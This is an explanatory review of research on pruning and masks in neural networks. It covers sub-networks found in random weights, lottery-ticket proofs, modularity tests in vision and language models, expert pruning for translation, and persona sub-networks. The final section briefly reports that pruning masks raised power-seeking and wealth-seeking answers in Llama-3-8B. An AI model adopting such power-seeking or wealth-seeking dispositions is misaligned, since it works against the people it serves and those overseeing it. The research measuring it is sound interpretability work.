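| Pretrained network with known sharing | Procedure reports sharing | Procedure reports sharing | Procedure reports separation after fine-tuning | Procedure reports separation even with frozen weights | Procedure reports separation as the penalty grows |

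## Can pruning create a sub-network in a model that never learned the task?

Pruning can create a sub-network that performs a task the model never learned. Researchers have found masks that turn networks with random weights into working image classifiers. Finding a sub-network that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the task before pruning. Removing the sub-network from the full model is a better test. Lepori and colleagues ran both tests on trained and untrained networks, and only half of their removal results were clear.

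### Choosing a mask is a form of training

Like fine-tuning, a mask search uses gradient descent to adjust a large set of numbers to reduce a loss on labelled examples. Unlike fine-tuning, it can only keep or remove each weight θi, which changes the weight by 0 or −θi. Fine-tuning could in principle make the same changes. A mask holds only one bit per weight, but for BERT that is still 110 million bits, and the search can use examples of the task to set every one of them.

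Suppose a task requires a connection with a weight of 0.50, but the network has five parallel connections with random weights of 0.83, −0.61, 0.37, −0.12 and 0.26. There are 32 ways to keep or remove them. Keeping only the last three gives a total of 0.51. If the task requires 0.20 instead, keeping only the first two gives 0.22. The weights are the same in both cases, so only the choice of which to keep is specific to the task. Each additional connection doubles the number of choices, and the best available total quickly gets closer to the target.

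In ordinary pruning, the choice of which weights to remove also carries information from training, as Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They trained small networks, marked the weights that ended up smallest for pruning, reset the others to their initial random values and retrained only those. Freezing the pruned weights at zero generally worked better than freezing them at their initial values. They suspected that most of these weights had been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero continued that movement. They then froze a pruned weight at zero only if it had shrunk, and otherwise at its initial value. The networks did as well as those with all pruned weights at zero when few weights were pruned, and better when many were, which supports their explanation.

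### Masks over random weights

If a mask carries information from training, it might improve a network whose weights have had no training at all. Zhou and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%. They first took masks from trained copies of the networks, keeping weights that ended training large and with their original sign. They then froze the random weights and trained masks directly. The best accuracies, for a fully connected network on the digits and a six-layer convolutional one on the photographs, were:

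| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask from a trained copy | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Random signs, learned mask, rescaled layers | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Trained weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

In the third row, every weight in a layer has the same size and a random sign. The method does slightly more than select weights, because it also scales up the layer to make up for the weights that the mask removes, but it doesn't train any individual weight.

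*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to ImageNet, a set of photographs that is much harder to classify. Its algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trains the scores with a straight-through estimator. The algorithm found a sub-network with 73.3% accuracy in a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large convolutional network. This sub-network was as accurate as a fully trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, but less accurate than a Wide ResNet-50 with all its weights trained, which reached 78.1%.

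They explain the result by the number of possible sub-networks. Let q be the tiny probability that a given sub-network happens to perform well, and S the number of sub-networks. If we treat the sub-networks as independent, the probability that none of them performs well is

(1 − q)^S

With q at one in a million and S at ten million, this is already below 0.01%, and S grows extremely fast with the width of the network. Consistent with this, accuracy in the experiments was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Wider networks also gave better sub-networks for the same number of weights kept. A weight-level search has more masks to choose from in a larger model, so the risk that it creates a sub-network is higher.

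A single network with random weights can supply sub-networks for many tasks. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) froze one such network and learned a separate mask for each of 2,500 tasks. Each task used MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. The network itself had no learned functions, but someone who saw only the masks and their accuracies might conclude that it had thousands of specialized parts.

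### Why a wide random network contains other networks

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) turns this observation into a theorem about fully connected networks with the ReLU function, σ(a) = max(a, 0). The target can be any such network F with d inputs, l layers and n neurons per layer, provided that no layer's weight matrix lengthens a vector and no single weight exceeds 1/√k in absolute value, where k is the number of inputs to that layer. The permitted error ε and the probability of failure δ can each take any value between 0 and 1.

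Now draw a random network G with 2l layers and weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask m for which

|G_m(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

where G_m is the sub-network that the mask keeps. "Wide enough" means a width that grows as a polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The sub-network has about as many weights as F, up to a constant factor.

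The proof starts by copying a single weight w, which multiplies an input x. Any number a equals σ(a) − σ(−a), so the random network needs one path that produces σ(wx) and another that produces −σ(−wx). If the mask removes all but one of a hidden neuron's incoming weights, the neuron contributes u·σ(vx), where v is the remaining incoming weight and u is the outgoing one. To copy w = 0.3, we could use one neuron with v = 0.5 and u = 0.6, and another with v = −0.4 and u = −0.75. Their contributions add up to 0.3x, since they are 0.3 and 0 when x = 1, and 0 and −0.3 when x = −1.

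Random weights won't match these values exactly, but they only need to come close. For a target neuron with d inputs, each path can be off by up to ε/2d, and a random hidden neuron is this close with probability of order ε/d. A layer much wider than d/ε will very probably contain a suitable neuron for every path. Repeating the construction for every neuron and layer copies the whole target network. Each target layer takes two random layers, so G has to be twice as deep.

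Later proofs need much less width. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, describe a method that adds up several random paths, as in the example with five connections, so the required width grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. They also extend the result to attention and to transformers without normalization layers. An attention head multiplies its inputs by the query and key matrices, and only their product affects where the head attends. A mask on two random matrices can make their product approximate any suitable target.

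These theorems don't cover BERT directly, because BERT has normalization layers and narrow attention heads. In the theorem for attention, a head's width must grow faster than its input's width, but in BERT's base version each head has width 64 and its input has width 768. The theorems also guarantee only that a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible set of data, but the image experiments show that a search can often find a good one.

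How easily pruning can create a sub-network depends heavily on whether the mask removes individual weights or larger parts, such as whole neurons. Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is only about as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training the output weights. In general, a network pruned this way can't efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron, while one pruned by individual weights can. A sub-network made of whole neurons or heads is therefore harder to create from random weights, though the proof for neurons covers only two-layer networks.

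### How far a mask gets without pretraining

A mask search can therefore succeed without pretraining, but pretraining may still make it far more successful. To measure the difference in BERT, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, froze its weights and trained a mask over its neurons together with a small output layer. They then repeated this with random weights in BERT's layers, and again with random word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual words) as well.

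| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, pretrained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The first task depends heavily on which word is present, so a mask gets most of its score with only the embeddings pretrained. For the other two tasks, pretraining the layers adds 20 to 33 points. A mask over neurons can learn, but in these experiments it learned much less than ordinary training. Fine-tuning all the weights of the completely random model scored 74.5 on dependencies and 70.1 on names.

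Cao and colleagues also tried a much coarser mask that kept or removed each of 72 large weight matrices as a whole. The pretrained model still did well on parts of speech and dependencies. A mask of 72 bits can't hold much information about grammar, so most of that ability must have come from the pretrained weights and the trained output layer. The location of the sub-networks also supports this conclusion. In the pretrained model, they were concentrated in particular layers, and the sub-networks for parts of speech were in earlier layers than those for names. In the model with random layers, they were spread evenly through the network.

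### Adapting a model with a mask alone

Some researchers now use masks instead of fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted vision-language models by freezing the weights of the language model and of the component that feeds it image features, then training a mask value for each weight in selected layers. With the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised the score on GQA, a test of answering questions about images, from 5.7 to 59.5. Full fine-tuning reached 58.3, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices, reached 55.6. Masking also scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on GQA with the other three language models they tried.

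Their main results use soft masks, whose values range from 0 to 1, so the masks can shrink weights as well as select them. Masks limited to 0 or 1 also worked, scoring 59.1 on GQA, compared with 57.8 for full fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as uncovering abilities that the model already had. The rise from 5.7 to 59.5 doesn't establish this, because masks can also produce high scores from random weights. It is still plausible, since a pretrained model may contain much of the information needed to answer a question but fail to answer in the expected form. Running the same mask training on a randomly weighted model would show how much of the gain depends on pretraining.

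### Two subroutines in one model

*Break It Down* tested whether a network that learns a compound rule handles the rule's two conditions, which the paper calls subroutines, in separate parts. For images, the subroutines were "inside", "contact" and "number" (whether an image has the right number of shapes), and each of the three rules combined two of them. For text, the rules concerned grammatical agreement. In one, the model saw four sentences and had to find the one whose subject or verb had the wrong number, as in "the farmer near the parents are old". One subroutine detected the subject's number and the other detected the verb's. The second language rule worked the same way for words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

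They used two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. They left out a vision transformer because it never learned the rules well enough. For each rule, they trained three models from different random seeds. Almost all scored above 99%, but one ResNet50 reached only 75.9% on the inside-contact rule. They then froze the weights and learned three masks for each subroutine in each model. Each image result therefore comes from nine masks but only three independently trained models.

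Lepori and colleagues trained the model only on the compound rule, in which an image had to satisfy both conditions. To find the "inside" mask, they used a different task, in which only "inside" mattered and the shapes could touch or not. Training the mask on these new labels could have created an "inside" detector that the model itself didn't use.

They therefore tested both the sub-network and the model with it removed. In one test set the odd image broke only the "inside" condition, and in another it broke only the "contact" condition. If the model is modular, the "inside" sub-network should do well on the first set and badly on the second. Removing it should have the opposite effect.

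In all 16 combinations of model type, rule and subroutine, the sub-networks did significantly better on their own subroutine than on the other. Removing them produced a significant difference between the two subroutines, at the 5% level, in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The table lists the subroutines with a significant difference and those whose result also differed significantly from the result in untrained models.

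| Model | Rule | Removal had a significantly different effect on the two subroutines | Result differed significantly from untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside-contact | Neither | Neither |
| ResNet50 | Inside-number | Both | Both |
| ResNet50 | Number-contact | Contact | Contact |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside-contact | Contact | No comparison |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside-number | Neither | No comparison |
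| Wide ResNet50 | Number-contact | Contact | No comparison |
| BERT-Small | Subject-verb agreement | Subject | Both |
| BERT-Small | Pronoun agreement | Both | Both |

Only two of the eight rows have a significant effect in both directions. With three models per rule, a missing effect may reflect the small sample, so the other six rows don't rule out modularity in those networks. But the evidence for a clean division is much more limited than the success of the sub-networks alone would suggest.

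The number-contact rule in ResNet50 gave the most uneven result. Removing the "contact" sub-network mainly harmed "contact", but removing the "number" sub-network did not mainly harm "number". Lepori and colleagues conclude that the network handled "contact" in a small, modular part and "number" more diffusely. The mask sizes complicate this conclusion. In two of the three models, the "contact" masks kept between 31% and 42% of the weights they covered, all in the later layers. The "number" masks in those models covered the whole network but kept less than 3% of it. The "contact" sub-networks were also many times larger in absolute terms.

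"Contact" may also simply have been the more fragile subroutine. It was the only one with a significant effect in Wide ResNet50, and the effect appeared under both rules that included it.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the masks themselves in one ResNet50 trained on the inside-number rule. Repeated "inside" masks were nearly identical, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while repeated "number" masks had an IoU between 0.13 and 0.52. To compare the two subroutines, they took the weights that all three masks for each subroutine had kept. The IoU between these two sets was at most 0.12 in the convolutional layers and about 0.24 and 0.32 in the final two layers. They read the low overlap as further evidence of modularity. However, the original masks kept about 27% and 15% of the weights, and two random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11, so most of the low overlap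 could be due to chance.

Lepori and colleagues also repeated the search for subroutines after pruning the three ResNet50 models for the number-contact rule, using a mask that preserved performance on the whole rule. The results closely resembled those from the unpruned models, so this kind of pruning didn't create a cleaner division. However, the pruning left the remaining weights unchanged, unlike pruning with retraining.

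### The same search in untrained networks

Lepori and colleagues ran their random control on ResNet50 and BERT-Small, and the search also found sub-networks there that performed one subroutine but not the other. In ResNet50, the sub-networks from trained and untrained models didn't differ significantly in this respect for any of the six combinations of rule and subroutine. In BERT-Small, they did differ for three of the four combinations. So for ResNet50, the performance of a sub-network by itself revealed almost nothing about what the model had learned.

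Removing the sub-networks from the untrained ResNet50 models left accuracy on both subroutines at chance. But in the untrained BERT-Small models, removal often left accuracy high on the target subroutine and low on the other, the reverse of what a modular model should show. The random weights could possibly still identify some odd-one-out sentences from a single word, such as "themselves" among "himself" and "herself".

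Three of the ResNet50 results did not differ from those in untrained models: "inside" and "contact" under the inside-contact rule, and "number" under the number-contact rule. These are the same three that showed no significant effect of removal. The other seven results did differ, but for the verb in BERT-Small, the trained models showed no significant effect. The difference arose at least partly because untrained models tended to show the reverse pattern. A significant difference from an untrained model is therefore not always evidence of modularity.

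The comparison also has a limit that testing more random models wouldn't remove. An untrained network has no learned subroutines, so ablation has little to damage selectively. The control shows that the mask search doesn't produce the modular pattern in such a network, but not what the search would do in a trained network whose two subroutines share most of their weights.

### How the choice of settings affects the result

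Lepori and colleagues chose the settings for each mask search by how selective the damage was on validation data. This could have produced a modular result in two ways, the first of which is luck. The validation sets for the pronoun rule had 200 examples for each subroutine. If accuracy is around 50%, the difference in accuracy between two such sets has a standard error of about 5 points. The best of 24 independent settings would show a difference of about 10 points on average, even if none had any real effect. Retraining the masks and scoring them on separate test data guards against this.

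The second is a real difference between settings. Some may remove weights that both subroutines need, while others separate the subroutines more cleanly. The setting that separates them best on validation data will also tend to separate them well on test data. The published results therefore show whether some setting can separate the subroutines, but they are weaker evidence of how separate the subroutines would look under a typical setting. The size of the effect is best read as a favourable estimate.

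This selection is unlikely to explain the strongest results by itself. Training rewarded each mask for performance on the target subroutine and for small size, but never for selective damage, which affected only the choice among 24 settings. If two subroutines used exactly the same weights in the same way, every setting should harm both, leaving no selective one to choose. Selection matters more when the subroutines share some weights or when one is more fragile than the other. The two rows with effects in both directions are therefore the most convincing, while selection could most easily explain the rows with an effect in only one direction.

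The random control shows that these settings do not produce selective damage in every network, but the trained models still have the advantage of settings chosen for them. Removing that advantage would require searching all 24 settings for every random model too, which would repeat the most computationally demanding step of the study.

Moving a sub-network into another model might look like an independent test. In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) trained a transformer to compute the remainder when a + ab is divided by 7. They used 50,000 examples of ab to find a sub-network for that term, copied it into a new, otherwise random network, and trained the new network on a² + ab. With 1,000 examples that made the new rule unambiguous, it reached nearly perfect accuracy, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6%. Copied sub-networks also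 worked much better than randomly chosen ones.

The copied weights clearly helped the new network, but the mask search had itself trained on 50,000 examples of ab. The search could have found a sub-network that already multiplied or assembled one, and either could have helped. One way to distinguish these would be to learn a mask for ab in an untrained network and copy that sub-network instead. If it helped just as much, the benefit wouldn't depend on the first model having learned to multiply.

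### Models with and without pretraining

The main experiments in *Break It Down* trained models from random weights, but Lepori and colleagues also trained some from pretrained weights. They used publicly available weights from language pretraining for BERT-Small and pretrained ResNet50 themselves with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. They then trained each model on a compound rule and repeated the mask search and ablation.

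In language, the pretrained models showed the modular pattern more reliably than the models trained from scratch on every rule, and their results varied less between random seeds. Their sub-networks were also often smaller. For the singular version of subject-verb agreement, the masks kept between 0.3 and 3.4 million weights in the models trained from scratch, and between about 8,500 and 840,000 in the pretrained ones. Removing a smaller sub-network tends to do less incidental damage, which may partly explain why the pattern was more reliable in the pretrained models. The comparison is weakest for the singular pronoun rule, because two of the three pretrained models failed to learn it, with accuracies around 65%.

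In vision, pretraining made no consistent difference. This doesn't have to reflect a difference between images and text, because the models were pretrained very differently. BERT-Small was pretrained on a broad body of text, where grammatical number is useful in many contexts. ResNet50 was pretrained only on images from the study's own three training sets, and SimCLR didn't specifically reward separating "inside" from "contact".

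The language result shows that the starting weights affect how modular a model looks after training on a rule. If training on the rule created the whole division whatever the starting weights, pretraining shouldn't have mattered. But Lepori and colleagues searched for masks only after that training, when every weight could already have changed. Pretraining may have supplied separate detectors for the subject and the verb, or only made them easier to build.

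## Do task-specific sub-networks appear when the pretrained weights are left unchanged?

Researchers have found task-selective parts in networks whose weights they left unchanged, so these parts can appear without a separate fine-tuning run for each task. But the separation is rarely complete, and some networks share almost everything between tasks. Because a mask search can find working sub-networks even in random weights, the most convincing results come from removing parts of the full model.

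### Two operations in one small network

In their addition and multiplication experiment, Csordás and colleagues used two-digit numbers and kept only the last two digits of each answer (arithmetic modulo 100). Both operations used the same 42 inputs and 20 outputs, and two of the inputs indicated which operation to perform. The experiment tested a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works over several time steps.

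In both networks, the masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so even if it contained every weight in the addition mask, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence of separation here. The ablation results described earlier are more informative, and they showed that addition depended heavily on the weights for multiplication but not the reverse.

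Csordás and colleagues also gave each sub-network the wrong instruction. The feedforward network tended to ignore it. With only the weights for addition left, it added the numbers even when instructed to multiply. This could mean that the network has a separate part for each operation, but the mask search could also explain it. The search for the addition mask used only addition problems, so removing the connections that distinguish the two instructions probably had little effect on accuracy. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

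### The same sum twice

The task of computing a + b and c + d with separate inputs and outputs tests whether networks reuse their parts. Csordás and colleagues removed everything in the mask for one sum and measured accuracy on both:

| Network | Removed mask | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | a + b | 2% | 100% |
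| LSTM | c + d | 99% | 2% |

The damage is highly selective in both directions, and it occurs without fine-tuning. But the two functions are identical, so the separation reflects where the numbers enter and leave the network rather than a difference in what it computes. Much of the damage also came from cutting the input and output connections, since removing the hidden weights alone had left accuracy at around 90% on both sums.

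Csordás and colleagues suspect that the need for routing keeps networks from reusing modules. To compute both a + b and c + d with one adder, a network would have to bring c and d to the place where it adds a and b, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. Ordinary weights would have to do this routing and the arithmetic at the same time, so learning a second adder may be easier. Similarly, a language model might use two separate sub-networks to do the same work on tasks that come in different formats.

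They found another failure of reuse with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. They trained networks on all command types, froze the weights and learned masks on smaller selections. One selection contained "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in combinations. The full network could handle combinations with "jump", but the sub-network learned from this selection did much worse on them. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action.

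If the network had applied one general rule for "twice" to every verb, the selection should have preserved that rule. Instead, the network seems to have used some weights only for particular combinations. The experiment also shows that a mask depends heavily on the examples used to find it, so a mask for "coding" or "translation" is specific to the dataset that represents the task.

### Single image classes

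Csordás and colleagues also found separable parts in image classifiers, which they had expected to rely heavily on shared features. They took convolutional networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and learned a mask using photographs of only nine, leaving out airplanes, for example. They preserved the connections to the output for the missing class, so the network could still give that answer. Accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. The masked network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

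These networks clearly had weights that one class needed and the others didn't, but the experiment may exaggerate how separate the classes were. When the search for a mask uses only nine classes, recognising the tenth doesn't improve the result, but stopping the network from wrongly answering with the tenth does. Among the many masks that work for the nine classes, the search may therefore favour one that suppresses the tenth.

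How cleanly a network divides also depends on how it was trained. Shi and colleagues compared different penalties on the weights of their five-rule arithmetic networks. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, gave compact sub-networks that preserved their own rule. An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights and mostly just shrinks them, gave larger sub-networks that performed worse on their own rule and were less specialized in the deeper layers. Ordinary training often uses something close to an L2 penalty, so typical networks may divide less cleanly than the L1 results suggest.

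Shi and colleagues also recombined parts of the sparse networks without changing any weights. They connected extracted sub-networks through different pathways and reproduced a composite rule that the network had learned. Because the researchers did the recombining, the result doesn't contradict the finding that networks rarely reuse modules by themselves.

### One network, several targets

The two sums had separate inputs. Liu and colleagues studied nearly the opposite case, a navigation network whose tasks share all their inputs except a label. In HoloOcean, an underwater simulator, the network steers a vehicle towards a chosen species, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, a similar network collects objects of one of four colours. The label is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for the current target. A comparison of the masks for the different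 targets gave these results:

| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that pruning removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Active weights shared by all tasks | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Active weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Share of the task-specific weights that connect the label to the first hidden layer | 81.25% | 85.46% |

Only about 0.3% of the active weights in MiniGrid and 0.2% in HoloOcean are task-specific and do not come from the label. Almost all the specialization is at the input, where it looks more like a switch than a set of modules.

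The way the tasks are encoded makes this result almost inevitable. While the vehicle is looking for a crab, the input for "shell" is always 0. The weights leaving that input are therefore always multiplied by zero, so removing them doesn't change the output, and the sparsity penalty ensures that the mask search removes them. The crab mask will drop the shell connections regardless of how the rest of the network works. The crab sub-network may then fail to find shells only because its "shell" input is disconnected.

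An input switch could still count as functional separation in a narrow sense. If cutting the label connections for one species in the full network disabled that task and left the others intact, those connections would be necessary for that task only. Liu and colleagues leave this ablation to future work. Even if it had that effect, it would locate only the instruction to find crabs, for example, and the tasks would still share the ability to steer.

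The amount of sharing is also hard to interpret. The masks had to reproduce the full network's estimate of how good each action was, which is stricter than having to choose the same action. So the masks may have kept weights that slightly adjust these estimates without affecting where the vehicle goes.

In HoloOcean, the full network had also learned a weak policy that performed about equally on every task, and its sub-networks did not become markedly worse on other targets. The full network hardly distinguished between species, so the sub-networks had little to specialize in. MiniGrid provides better evidence, since its full network was well trained and most of its sub-networks did best on their own colour, though the one for blue objects was less consistent.

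### Groups of neurons in language models

Language models learn a far wider range of abilities, which leaves more room for specialization. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for specialization in two of Google's models, T5 and the mixture-of-experts model Switch Transformer. They used 576 small tests of three kinds: telling two senses of a word apart, recognizing facts, and language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they measured how well each neuron's activation alone predicted the right answer and selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer. They called an expert "functional" if it contained significantly more of these neurons than chance would predict.

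In Switch Transformer, 21.9% of experts were functional for the language tasks. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the same neurons into random groups, the figure fell to 0.3%, and with untrained weights it was 0.1%. The contrast was much weaker for word senses, at 35.4% for the real experts and 22.6% for random groups. Pretraining had concentrated some kinds of neurons in particular experts. The experts' roles settled after about 15% of pretraining, whereas those of individual neurons settled after about 75%.

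Researchers sorted T5's feed-forward neurons into groups, called experts, without changing any weights. To test whether these groups mattered, they added noise to the most predictive experts. Adding noise to 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of all experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to near chance.

But Zhang and colleagues chose these experts for their combined importance to four datasets, and disturbing them also harmed performance on five other datasets. The experts seem to matter for language tasks in general. The averages don't show that the model could fail at one task and still perform another, so they are weak evidence that it has a separate part for each task.

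Their test on Switch Transformer is even weaker evidence about pretrained weights, because they fine-tuned the model after restricting it to certain experts, and fine-tuning could have changed what any of those experts did. The model scored 74.45 with only functional experts and 72.78 with only non-functional ones, compared with 73.23 when unrestricted.

### Removing the ability to code

Selective pruning tests more directly whether one ability can be removed while others remain. The method compares how active each neuron is on two kinds of text, then removes the neurons that are more active on one of them. In early experiments on Meta's OPT and Galactica models, it separated code from general text fairly well. On a scale where 0% means that both abilities decline together and 100% means that one disappears before the other declines, the larger models reached about 65% to 75%. For Python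 against other code, they reached only about 20% to 35%. Small models scored between 0% and 20% on that comparison, at times hardly better than removing neurons at random.

Selective pruning in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) worked less well on smaller models and on the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout (randomly disabling units during training). It also remained unclear whether pruning away the ability to code removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

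Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, then applied the method to many kinds of text in Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned language model. For each kind, they removed enough feed-forward neurons to lower next-token accuracy by about a fifth, which meant removing 3.4% of them on average. Removing the neurons selected for code left the model with 78% of its original accuracy on code and 86% on Stack Exchange, which includes many programming questions. On the collections of ordinary and scientific text, it kept 93% to 99%.

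Other removals were less selective. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers left 78% of the model's accuracy on those papers but only 44% of its accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament. Neurons that are unusually active on one kind of text can evidently be even more important for another.

The modest target may also make the abilities look more separable than they are. The model kept most of its ability to predict code after the neurons for code were removed. Eliminating the rest might require removing neurons that other abilities depend on. Pochinkov and colleagues saw this in an image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where the damage became much less selective when they aimed for an 80% loss on one group of classes instead of 50%.

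They also selected neurons in randomly initialised copies of both models, using one random seed for each. The pattern of overlap between categories was partly the same as in the trained models. They interpret this as an inherent structure that training refines. A simpler explanation is that similar texts share many words, so they will activate similar neurons even in a random network. They compared only which neurons the method selected, so we don't know whether removing those neurons from the random model would have had any selective effect.

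### Six larger models and 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* handles shared vocabulary more carefully. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron's importance score is the difference in its activation between the two questions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron that responds only to the presence of numbers has nearly the same activation on both questions, so it gets a low score.

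The six models have between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. The researchers disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for each task by replacing their activations with those from the alternative question. The average loss of accuracy was:

| Source of the disabled neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
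| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all domains, the losses averaged 25.9% when the disabled neurons belonged to the task's own domain and 2.5% when they belonged to another. Tasks in each domain also did much worse without their own domain's neurons than without another domain's, so differences in how easily tasks are disrupted can't fully explain the pattern. The pattern held in all six models, and replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results.

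GPT-2, a much older model, served as a control because it could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. GPT-2 can represent what words about people and objects mean, so differences in meaning between the domains don't seem to be enough to produce the full pattern. In a further control, similarity in meaning between prompts could not fully explain the overlap between neurons.

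This is strong evidence that large language models contain functionally separate groups of neurons even without fine-tuning for each task. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect instead of training a mask, so their method is much less likely to create a sub-network that wasn't already there. But the groups correspond to broad domains, not single tasks. If disabling the neurons for one arithmetic task also harms other formal reasoning, those tasks share neurons, and two tasks from the same domain may not have separate sub-networks.

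Tasks in different domains also share some of their top neurons, with an average overlap of 3.0%, compared with 12.9% for tasks in the same domain. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by 0.1% at most, so even very different tasks share far more neurons than expected by chance.

### Whole experts

In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers of 32 experts each. For each token, a component called the router selects four experts per layer and sets how much each contributes. They recorded these contributions while the model translated, then removed the experts that contributed least. They kept more experts in layers where routing differed most between languages.

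The table gives average translation quality for German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, to and from English, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these models was trained after pruning.

| Experts removed | Least-used experts | Random experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 25% | 0.881 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.377 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.008 |

The experts are not interchangeable, since removing a random half ruins translation, while removing the least-used half barely affects it. The search is also unlikely to have assembled a translator from unrelated parts, because it involved only 768 keep-or-remove choices, based on which experts the model already used. A selection based on the four languages also worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not used to make it.

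Martin and colleagues also tried removing the most-used experts first. This harmed translation more than random removal did, so the experts they normally keep are important as a group. With 75% of experts removed, the sets kept for different languages had an IoU of about 0.6, compared with about 0.14 for random choices of eight experts per layer.

Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so their results don't show how much pruning damages other tasks. The experts they kept might be specialized for translation, or they might form a general core that the model needs for almost everything. When they pruned more heavily, the model often produced malformed answers or got stuck in loops, though the translations it completed could still be good. The researchers suggest that the kept experts also support following instructions and formatting answers. Testing the pruned model on mathematics,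 and testing translation after keeping only the experts that mathematics uses most, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Single weights and personas

At the other extreme, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, pruned individual weights from Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the model examples of a persona and scored each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the average size of the activation it receives:

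S_ij = |w_ij| · E|h_j|

Here w_ij connects input j to output i, and h_j is the activation of input j. For each output, the pruning method kept the weights with the highest scores. The share kept was fixed, at 40% in many experiments. The method used no gradients or retraining.

On a test of power-seeking answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57.0% with the mask, compared with 45.5% when a prompt described the persona and 69.5% after fine-tuning. For wealth-seeking, the three scores were 64.0%, 47.5% and 71.5%. The method also worked on a version of Llama-2-13B without instruction tuning, so the effect didn't require that later stage of training.

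Applying masks for personality types reduced Llama-3-8B's general abilities only slightly. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.378 to 0.369, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.675 to 0.668. However, the unpruned model's MMLU score was not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, so it had little room to fall.

In Llama-2-13B, masks for opposite personality traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, so the sub-networks were almost identical. Small differences in a mask can still change behaviour, but with this much overlap, the personas do not each have their own part of the model.

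Ye and colleagues introduced a contrastive method to increase the separation. It compares the scores for two opposing personas and prevents their masks from selecting the same weights. This raised the wealth-seeking score in Llama-3-8B from 64.0% to 69.5%. Because the method itself prevents overlap, the masks' separation is not evidence of how the model was organised beforehand.

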